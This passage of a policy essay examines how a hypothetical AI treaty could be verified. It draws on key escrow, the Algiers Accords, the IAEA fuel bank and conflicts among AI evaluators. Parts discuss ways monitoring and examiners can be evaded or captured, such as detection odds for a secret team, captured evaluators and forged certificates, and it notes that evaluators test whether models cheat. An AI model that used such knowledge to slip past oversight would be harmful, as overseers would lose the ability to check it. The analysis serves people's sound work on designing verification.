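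The split protected callers against one corrupt official, but many critics feared the government itself. The split gave much less protection against that, since both offices belonged to the executive branch.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way to use the chip without leaving investigators a working key. Each call began with a block of data containing the chip's identifier and an encrypted copy of the call's key. The receiving chip would decrypt the call only if the block was valid, but it checked the block with a 16-bit code, which has only 65,536 possible values. A caller could try random blocks until one passed, which Blaze estimated would take about 42 minutes on average. The call would then have the chip's full encryption, and investigators could not decrypt it with the two key halves held in escrow.

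Few people outside the government bought Clipper equipment, and the plan had effectively failed by 1996. Although the keys existed, Clipper's designers had not ensured that they would open every call. State B would likewise need to know that the key in escrow belongs to the model State A is using, so the hash check on the serving machines would have to cover the deposit too.

### Conditions that someone can certify

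Escrow has worked between governments that badly distrusted each other. At the start of 1981 Iran was holding 52 Americans, and the United States had frozen billions of dollars of Iranian assets. Neither wanted to act first. With Algeria as intermediary, they agreed on a sequence known as the Algiers Accords, which the Government of Algeria's *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981) and its attached undertakings set out:

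1. The United States transfers assets to the Bank of England, which holds them in the name of Algeria's central bank.
2. When the deposit reaches $7.955 billion in cash, gold and securities, Iran immediately brings about the Americans' safe departure.
3. The Algerian government certifies that all 52 have safely left Iran.
4. Algeria's central bank instructs the Bank of England to release the money.

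Until Algeria certified the departure, either government could withdraw on 72 hours' notice. If the United States gave notice but Algeria certified the departure within the 72 hours, the payment would still go ahead. If the notice ran out first, or if Iran withdrew, the money would return to the United States.

The Americans left Iran on 20 January. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1986) records that the Bank of England, on Algeria's instructions, then sent $3.667 billion to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to repay bank loans to Iran. Another $1.418 billion stayed in escrow for other debts and disputed sums, which left about $2.87 billion for Iran's central bank.

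The accords also created a security account to pay claims that Americans won against Iran at the tribunal. Half of the money arriving later from banks in the United States went into this account, up to $1 billion, and Iran had to top it up if the balance fell below $500 million. According to diplomatic notes on Overheid.nl (1981), the Dutch government's website, the two states chose the Dutch central bank to manage the bank that would hold the account.

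The release condition worked partly because it was easy to observe. Algeria had to establish only that 52 named people had left the country, and the Bank of England didn't have to judge anything. A treaty on AI could divide the work the same way, so that the key holders never decide whether the condition has been met. The treaty would also need supporting domestic law. The presidential order that authorised the American side of the escrow, published by The American Presidency Project, let the Treasury Secretary compel the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to take part. State A would need a similar power over a private developer.

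The nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan has conditions that take more judgement. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium for countries that cannot buy reactor fuel elsewhere. The IAEA will supply a member state only if:

- exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of uranium to a nuclear power plant;
- the state cannot get it from the market, another government or any other source;
- the agency's latest safeguards report found no diversion of the state's declared nuclear material;
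- the agency's board is not considering any safeguards issue there;
- the state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement that will cover the uranium.

The agency's director general decides whether a request meets these conditions, and the requesting state pays to restock the bank. Nobody knows how well the process would work in a crisis. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports that, according to the host plant, no country has asked for the reserve since it became operational in December 2019.

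Under the invented clause, each kind of deposit would need its own trigger:

| Deposit | Trigger | Who certifies it | Who receives the deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decryption key | A signed "pass" for weights with the same hash | The secretariat that stores the certificates | Approved serving machines |
| Copy of the weights and logs | A formal complaint from either state | Arbitrators | A sealed computer |
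| Money or chips | A finding that State A broke the clause | Arbitrators | State B, or nobody |

The treaty also has to say what happens if the certifiers do nothing. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, if a participant reported serious non-compliance to the UN Security Council, sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote but not the return of sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in August 2025, and the UN announced the return of sanctions a month later, although Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as invalid.

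Automatic release may suit money better than a decryption key. If the key were released when the certifiers failed to respond by a deadline, State A could deploy an untested model by obstructing them until then. So the key should stay in escrow by default, and the certifiers should have a deadline for explaining any delay.

State A's right to withdraw is harder to settle. State A would probably insist on getting its key back if the treaty collapsed, as the United States would have got the money back in 1981. Once State A gave notice, the lock would then last only until the notice period ended. State B would want that period to be several months, because seventy-two hours would give it little time to prepare.

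### Objections and old deposits

Businesses use escrow to protect themselves in case a supplier fails. A company that depends on another firm's software may ask that firm to deposit the source code with an escrow agent. The contract usually allows the agent to release the code if the supplier goes bankrupt, closes, or stops maintaining the software.

The customer sends the agent a written claim, and the agent informs the supplier, which often has about ten working days to object. If the supplier objects, the agent keeps the code until an arbitrator or court decides. A customer that gets the code may normally use it only to maintain the software it already has.

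An objection period would work reasonably well for evidence and compensation. State A could challenge a false accusation before losing its deposit, while arbitrators could examine the weights in a sealed computer. But the wait would do little for a customer who needed a security fix that day, or for State B if a hazardous model were already in use.

Software deposits also go out of date. A supplier may deposit version 3 but never version 7, or may leave out a tool needed to compile the code, much as Huawei sent incomplete code to Banbury for years. Some escrow agents will test-compile a deposit for an extra fee. AI models change at least as fast as other software, so the serving machines should load only versions that have a checked deposit.

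After a while, a deposit is of little use to State B but still a risk to State A. The treaty could set a deadline for complaints, perhaps two years after State A retires a model, and require the holders to destroy their key shares once the deadline passes. If nobody else has the key, the encrypted file becomes unreadable once three of the five holders have destroyed their shares.

The holders can also replace their shares without changing the key by jointly adding a random curve that is zero at x = 0. Adding 5x + x² to the earlier example changes the first three shares from 12, 21 and 34 to 18, 35 and 58, which still give 7. If the holders replaced their shares between January and June, a spy who stole one share in January and two more in June could not combine the three to recover the key.

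### How large a deposit has to be

A deposit of money or chips could discourage State A from breaking the clause even if nothing physically stopped it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a higher-stakes case, in which rivals fear that the United States will develop AI powerful enough to threaten their survival, and are tempted to attack before it does. The United States might reassure them by depositing money, other assets or computing power with a third party, which would return the deposit only if the United States kept its promise not to use its AI advantage to threaten their survival.

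The first of three difficulties Patell and Guest identify is when to return the deposit. If the United States got it back on a fixed date, it could break its promise the day after. One solution is to return it a long time after American AI reaches an agreed level, which would give rivals time to catch up or negotiate. Another is to deposit something that the United States can keep using indefinitely. They suggest housing many AI chips in a country over which Washington has little control. American companies could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word.

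The size of the deposit is also hard to set, because an amount large enough to deter a determined government may be too large for any government to accept. In one of the paper's models, an aggressive state that would gain V from breaking its promise and lose m by doing so keeps the promise only if V ≤ m. Powerful AI could make V enormous, and could also make a country so rich that a deposit that looks huge today would seem trivial. Patell and Guest speculate about adding to the deposit as the economy grows, or using things that AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts.

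The third difficulty is that a country with overwhelming military power might take its deposit back by force. The holder could destroy the assets as soon as it noticed an attack on a rival, so the United States would have to strike the rival and the holder at the same time. That would be harder than striking the rival alone, but perhaps not much harder for a country with such an advantage.

Patell and Guest call escrow speculative and think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to it today. But they argue that a modest deposit could still help, because rivals who are unsure whether the United States could or would threaten them may need only a little reassurance to decide against war.

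A deposit might be more practical under the invented clause, where the stakes are lower, but its size would have to account for State A's chance of escaping detection. With 300 traffic checks a day, State B had about a 59% chance of catching the secret weapons team within a month. If a month of secret use were worth $6 billion to State A, the deposit would have to exceed about $10 billion (6 ÷ 0.59) for cheating to lose money on average, though better detection would allow a smaller deposit.

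A host that physically controls the chips can seize them, but it can also attack their enclaves and perhaps steal any weights that State A loads, a risk that money in a bank does not carry. State A would prefer to put the chips in a friendly country, but State B might not trust that country to seize them. Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals could move computing power to neutral territory gradually and in step, so that neither risks much before they have seen the arrangement work.

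### When release would spread a dangerous model

Suppose that, under the treaty, State B would receive State A's weights if State A deployed a model that scored above 200. A breach would then give a second government a model with dangerous knowledge of biological and chemical weapons. State B could train away the model's refusals. It would also have a strong reason to exaggerate or provoke a breach.

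Harack and colleagues say that a government sharing AI knowledge would want to prevent the recipient from passing it on, diverting it to forbidden uses or letting others steal it. With model weights, all three are hard to police, because the recipient can make a perfect copy while the original stays where inspectors expect to find it. Limits on the uranium that the IAEA supplies are easier to police, because inspectors can weigh what is left and the reactor uses the fuel up. The recipient may use the uranium only as fuel for a power reactor, and may not enrich it further or re-export it without the agency's consent.

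A hazardous model should therefore never be given as compensation. State B could receive money instead. If arbitrators needed the weights as evidence, they could examine them in a sealed computer and publish only their finding. For a model that exists only in encrypted form, the penalty for a serious breach could be to destroy the key.

The case for releasing weights is stronger when the model is fairly harmless and other countries depend on it. If State B's hospitals used a medical model from State A, State B might want a guarantee that they could keep using it after a political quarrel, like the guarantee the fuel bank offers for uranium. Even then, the holder could keep the weights, run the model in a neutral data centre and send the hospitals only its answers. The hospitals could then go on using the model without the holder creating another copy that someone could steal.

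## Guarding against compromise and capture

Every examiner, sealed machine and key holder in the plan so far is worth corrupting. A false "pass" would let State A deploy a hazardous model with State B's approval, and a leak could give State B the weights. Intermediaries have failed in several ways before.

| Failure | Warning sign | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Infiltration by one side | Examiners collect more than their question requires | Staff and equipment that both sides can check |
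| Secret ownership | Unexplained design changes, owners nobody can name | Each side tests the product for itself |
| Dependence on the examined party | Results that cluster just inside the limit | Someone else chooses and pays the examiner |
| Bias | Findings that lean one way whatever the evidence | Examiners from opposed camps |
| Silenced insiders | Staff who stop talking to examiners | Written, reviewable reasons for dismissals |
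| Theft | Often nothing until someone uses the secrets | Fewer secrets, held for less time |

### Inspectors with hidden antennas

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. The commission had few staff of its own, so governments lent it inspectors and equipment. Some also gave it intelligence, which it needed because Iraq was hiding weapons.

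From 1996 UNSCOM secretly intercepted the communications of the Iraqi security services that it suspected of moving material ahead of inspections. The same services protected Saddam Hussein, so recordings of how they hid documents could also help someone trying to find him. The United States later took over much of the interception. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had also hidden antennas in the equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras. The antennas picked up Iraqi military communications, reportedly without UNSCOM's knowledge.

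The inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days. William Arkin, a military analyst, counted only 13 of about 100 targets as connected with banned weapons. Many of the others belonged to the security services and the Republican Guard, and Arkin argued that the inspectors' work had helped the planners choose them.

Iraq refused to let UNSCOM return. Iraq had obstructed the inspectors for years, so the spying can't explain the whole breakdown, but it gave Iraq a good argument for refusing. The UN replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, and inspections did not resume until November 2002. UNMOVIC employed its inspectors directly. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but sent none back.

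Those rules deal with divided loyalties among staff, but they would not have exposed an antenna inside a camera relay. Under the invented clause, State B's tap on State A's network is the closest equivalent to that relay, so State A's right to check what the tap sends is at least as important as any rule about who employs the inspectors.

### A supplier with hidden owners

The CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, bought the Swiss cipher-machine maker Crypto AG in 1970 for about $5.75 million, using a law firm in Liechtenstein to hide their names. More than 120 countries bought its machines over the decades, though the Soviet Union and China never did. The two agencies had many of the machines built so that American and German codebreakers could read the messages.

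Algeria and Iran were both customers. While Algeria was mediating between Washington and Tehran over the American hostages, the US National Security Agency was reading Algerian and Iranian messages. Bobby Ray Inman, the agency's director at the time, later said he could answer about 85% of President Carter's questions about how Iran was reacting. Algeria was an honest intermediary whose messages one side could read, but the exchange of hostages for money still went ahead.

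Some Crypto engineers noticed clues, such as outsiders supplying the designs and managers rejecting stronger ones. Iran arrested a company salesman, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months, though he knew nothing about the owners. The Baltimore Sun published much of the story in 1995, but many governments kept buying from the company. The ownership became public only in 2020, when Swiss parliamentary investigators also found that Swiss intelligence had known about it since 1993.

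A register of owners would probably not have helped, because the agencies had taken care to keep their names off the paperwork. State B's best protection is to compile the test program itself and check certificates with its own software, so that it doesn't have to rely on the supplier's identity.

### Who pays the examiner

The party being examined can influence its examiner openly, by paying for the examination. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for its audit in 2000 and another $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred audit firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

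Credit-rating agencies provide a cleaner comparison. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's mostly charged investors until 1974. In a 2012 study, John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's. Once Standard & Poor's charged issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was concentrated in bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit.

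The best evidence on how to fix the problem comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, published in 2013. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers took 473 factories and left about half under the old system. For the rest they made four changes:

1. They assigned the auditors at random.
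2. They paid them a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. They sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of factories broke the limit on particulates, but the repeat measurements showed that about 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a factory as complying when it wasn't, and the factories they audited also cut their pollution.

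The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much the payment alone achieved. It also relied on measurements that a second technician could repeat. Anyone with the weights and the questions can likewise repeat the 1,000-question test in the invented clause, but an audit of a laboratory's safety practices doesn't have that advantage.

The clause also hides the warning sign that appeared in Gujarat. State B sees only "pass", so it would not notice if all of State A's models scored between 190 and 200. The sealed program could keep the scores encrypted and report once a year whether an unusual number fell in that range. Such a cluster would be a good reason to investigate further, though it would not prove cheating, because an honest developer might also train its models to finish just under the limit.

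### Ties between evaluators and AI companies

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will attack Anthropic's models to expose flaws, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

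The two companies were already business partners. Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Accenture had announced a similar deal with OpenAI a few days before, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). If Faculty found a serious flaw in Claude, colleagues elsewhere in Accenture might have more trouble selling Claude.

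On the day of the September announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published the open letter on minimum conditions for evaluators. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the letter's terms on independence: developers should not own or govern an evaluator, the two should have no other significant commercial business with each other, and no payment should depend on the findings.

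Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, which the quoted terms would allow if the fee doesn't depend on the results. The joint business group is much harder to reconcile with those terms. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict and that Anthropic did not respond to its questions. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that independence and transparency were critical. Anthropic has said that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, so it seems to accept that the present arrangement isn't ideal.

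METR's *Featured Research* says that METR accepts no compensation for any of its risk assessments, although companies give it access to models and free use of them. It took nothing from OpenAI for its report on the Hugging Face attack, according to CNBC (2026). In August it announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

That help creates its own dependence. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. An unpaid evaluator also doesn't always control its own text. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its tests on Claude Opus 5.5, though METR approved the final version.

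The company can also limit how much time evaluators get. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI agreed to give it five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release and then gave it four. A voluntary standard for evaluators, AEF-1, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit the time available. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

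A developer might also buy its evaluator. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese summary of a report in The Information, says that in the summer of 2026 an OpenAI executive proposed paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, over four times its February valuation. Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers. In November it became one of OpenAI's four assessors. Anthropic had invested $1 million in it the year before.

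The refusal is reassuring, and a small stake doesn't amount to ownership. But other evaluators may hope for a similar offer, which would give them a reason not to offend the likely buyer. A purchase could also give one developer an evaluator's knowledge of that developer's rivals. Protos' *OpenAI eyes security firm purchase amid office bugging scandal*, again citing The Information, reports that OpenAI was in talks to buy Trail of Bits, the security firm that audited WhatsApp's private AI system. A treaty could bar any examiner from changing owners without both states' consent until several years after its last test.

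### The charge of ideological bias

Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump administration officials distrusted many of the best-qualified evaluators because of their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. Its supporters generally favour slowing AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

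Sacks and other critics have also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replied that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. That reply doesn't address the critics' concern about personal ties, which METR's own disclosures partly support. METR works in a shared research centre that also hosts some AI companies' staff, and some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, under which it discloses any conflicts it can't remove.

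The two complaints are that friends at Anthropic might make METR too lenient and that believing AI could cause human extinction might make it too harsh. Neither fits its published work very well, since METR rejected Anthropic's case on automated research in May and has also reported reassuring findings. But this record is short, and an evaluator's beliefs can influence which risks it studies even when every result is correct.

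Evaluators with no such ties are rare. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies. As for "pseudoscience", several evaluators agree that their methods are weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very difficult to use a test to draw conclusions about situations outside it. He still thought there was fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

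The administration softened its position in late September, when the White House accord recommended independent evaluators. Rival states would find a dispute about bias harder to settle, because each would expect the other's experts to share their government's outlook. The annex should therefore require methods that a sceptic can repeat.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Examiners also depend on employees who will tell them where to look. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

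The researchers say the reasons were pretexts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally, without details, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a statement in which he added that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor AI agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

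Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to revoke that access afterwards.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that their misconduct went beyond their contact with an outside evaluator. In a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denies that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. It also says that it agrees with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter and that it generally keeps employment matters private.

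Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI may have good evidence but be unable to publish it without revealing the secrets in question. Balesni worried that the company would use the dismissals to end its relationship with METR, but that has not happened so far. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, though it was narrower than METR wanted.

Whichever account is correct, the effect on examiners may be much the same. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Sensible engineers will say nothing if they can't tell which conversations are permitted and which could get them punished.

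Under the invented clause, State A could name engineers as contacts for the examiners, with a written list of what they may discuss. If State A removed one of them, it would have to give its reasons to the joint team, which could read the evidence inside the building. This would not stop State A from intimidating people, but the examiners would see each removal.

### Everyone's secrets in one place

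An examiner that serves several developers learns secrets from each of them. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture expects to do similar work for other AI companies. Accenture's evaluators could improve by comparing laboratories, but a spy who recruited one of them might learn about several laboratories at once.

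Suppose an examiner has a 5% chance each year of a theft that exposes all the secrets it holds. If five developers share one examiner, there is a 5% chance that all five lose their secrets. If each has a separate examiner with the same risk, there is about a 23% chance that at least one developer loses its secrets. The average loss is the same in both cases. Sharing an examiner is worse mainly because five developers' secrets attract more determined thieves than one developer's, although one large examiner may afford better security than five small ones.

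Developers have security weaknesses too. Protos reports that OpenAI found a sophisticated recording device in one of its conference rooms, and that the FBI arrested the engineer who had planted it. An examiner talking in that room could have been overheard without saying anything improper.

Attackers may also want to forge the examiner's signature. DigiNotar, a Dutch company, issued the digital certificates that let a web browser confirm it has reached a genuine site. In 2011 an intruder used its systems to create more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google that someone used to spy on about 300,000 internet users, mostly in Iran. DigiNotar knew about the break-in for weeks before it became public but did not disclose it. Once it was exposed, browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt within a month.

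The secretariat in the invented clause holds only hashes and certificates, but a thief who stole its signing key could forge a "pass". The secretariat should split that key among several holders, as with the key in escrow, and publish the hash of every certificate in a log that both states copy, so that a certificate missing from the log would be worthless. The examiners should leave State A's files on State A's premises wherever possible and delete their working notes after each test. A duty to report any suspected break-in to both states within a day would prevent a delay like DigiNotar's.

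### How well the safeguards work

The experiment in Gujarat strongly supports pooled funding, but public money has risks too, since a government can cut an examiner's budget after a report it dislikes. The two states could pay several years' costs in advance into an account that neither controls. The examined party can even supply the money if it can't withhold it, as when Iraq's oil revenue paid for UNMOVIC through an account that the UN ran. At the Huawei centre, by contrast, the vendor controlled both the funding and the letter of authority.

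Random assignment works best with many qualified examiners, but Andrew Freedman of the policy non-profit Fathom counts only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. If the two states approve 12 teams and State A has secretly captured three, a random draw has a 25% chance of picking a captured team. Over ten yearly draws, the chance of picking one rises to about 94%, so State A could hold back its hazardous model until a captured team is drawn. The annex should therefore require State A to commit to the model's hash before each draw. Drawing two teams and requiring both to agree would cut the chance of both being captured to about 4.5% per draw.

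Rotation keeps examiners from growing too close to the people they examine. American law makes the lead partner on a company's audit step aside after five years, though the firm can stay. In AI, each new examiner needs months to learn the systems and becomes another person who knows the laboratory's secrets. The states could rotate people every few years and stagger the changes, so that half the team always knows the systems.

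A ban on later employment addresses the worry that examiners hired from the AI industry will return to it. After the Enron scandal, Congress required auditors to wait a year before taking certain senior finance jobs at a company they had audited. A year is a long time in AI, so an unpaid ban would drive away the few people able to do the work. The joint fund should probably pay examiners' salaries during the ban, which would cost little compared with the value of an honest test.

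Examiners from opposed sides are the best defence against bias and against capture by State A, because State B's experts have a strong incentive to expose a false pass. They offer no protection against infiltration, since the governments that infiltrated UNSCOM wanted strict inspections. They may also disagree about everything, so a third examiner can break ties on the result, but both sides should have to agree before anyone opens additional files.

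Publicly stating what an examiner did not see takes almost no effort. thezvi quotes Apollo's promise that its two reports on OpenAI will list the questions it could not assess, and SecureBio's disclosure showed readers how hurried its work on Astra had been. Such statements can cover only the gaps that the examiner knows about. UNSCOM's leaders, for example, could not have disclosed the antennas because they reportedly didn't know about them.

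Penalties have a mixed record. Arthur Andersen and DigiNotar both went out of business, but only after the damage was done. A threat to ban an examiner is hard to believe when few others could replace it, so lesser penalties such as repaid fees or a year's suspension would be more credible. The accuracy bonus in the Gujarat study suggests that rewards can help too.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026, would begin to address some of this. It provides for independent verification organisations, which the government would license to test AI companies under Fathom's original proposal. Freedman, whose organisation helped to draft the bill, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators might "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their clients. That temptation will remain if developers can still choose among the licensed organisations.

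California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has signed two bills, one on verification organisations and one that creates a state registry of AI auditors. The version of the registry bill, AB 1405, that the state Assembly passed in 2025 would have let the public report misconduct by registered auditors. A registry makes bad auditors easier to identify, but it cannot make auditors independent without limits on their other business with the companies they audit and on taking jobs there later.

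The invented clause would allow a check that neither Accenture nor METR could easily undergo. The secretariat could occasionally send the examiners a decoy, a public model that scores 400 on the hazard test, disguised as a submission from State A. The first decoy would expose examiners who always report a pass. To catch examiners who lie only for State A, the decoy would have to look exactly like one of State A's real models, and State A would have to help prepare it without learning when the secretariat planned to use it.
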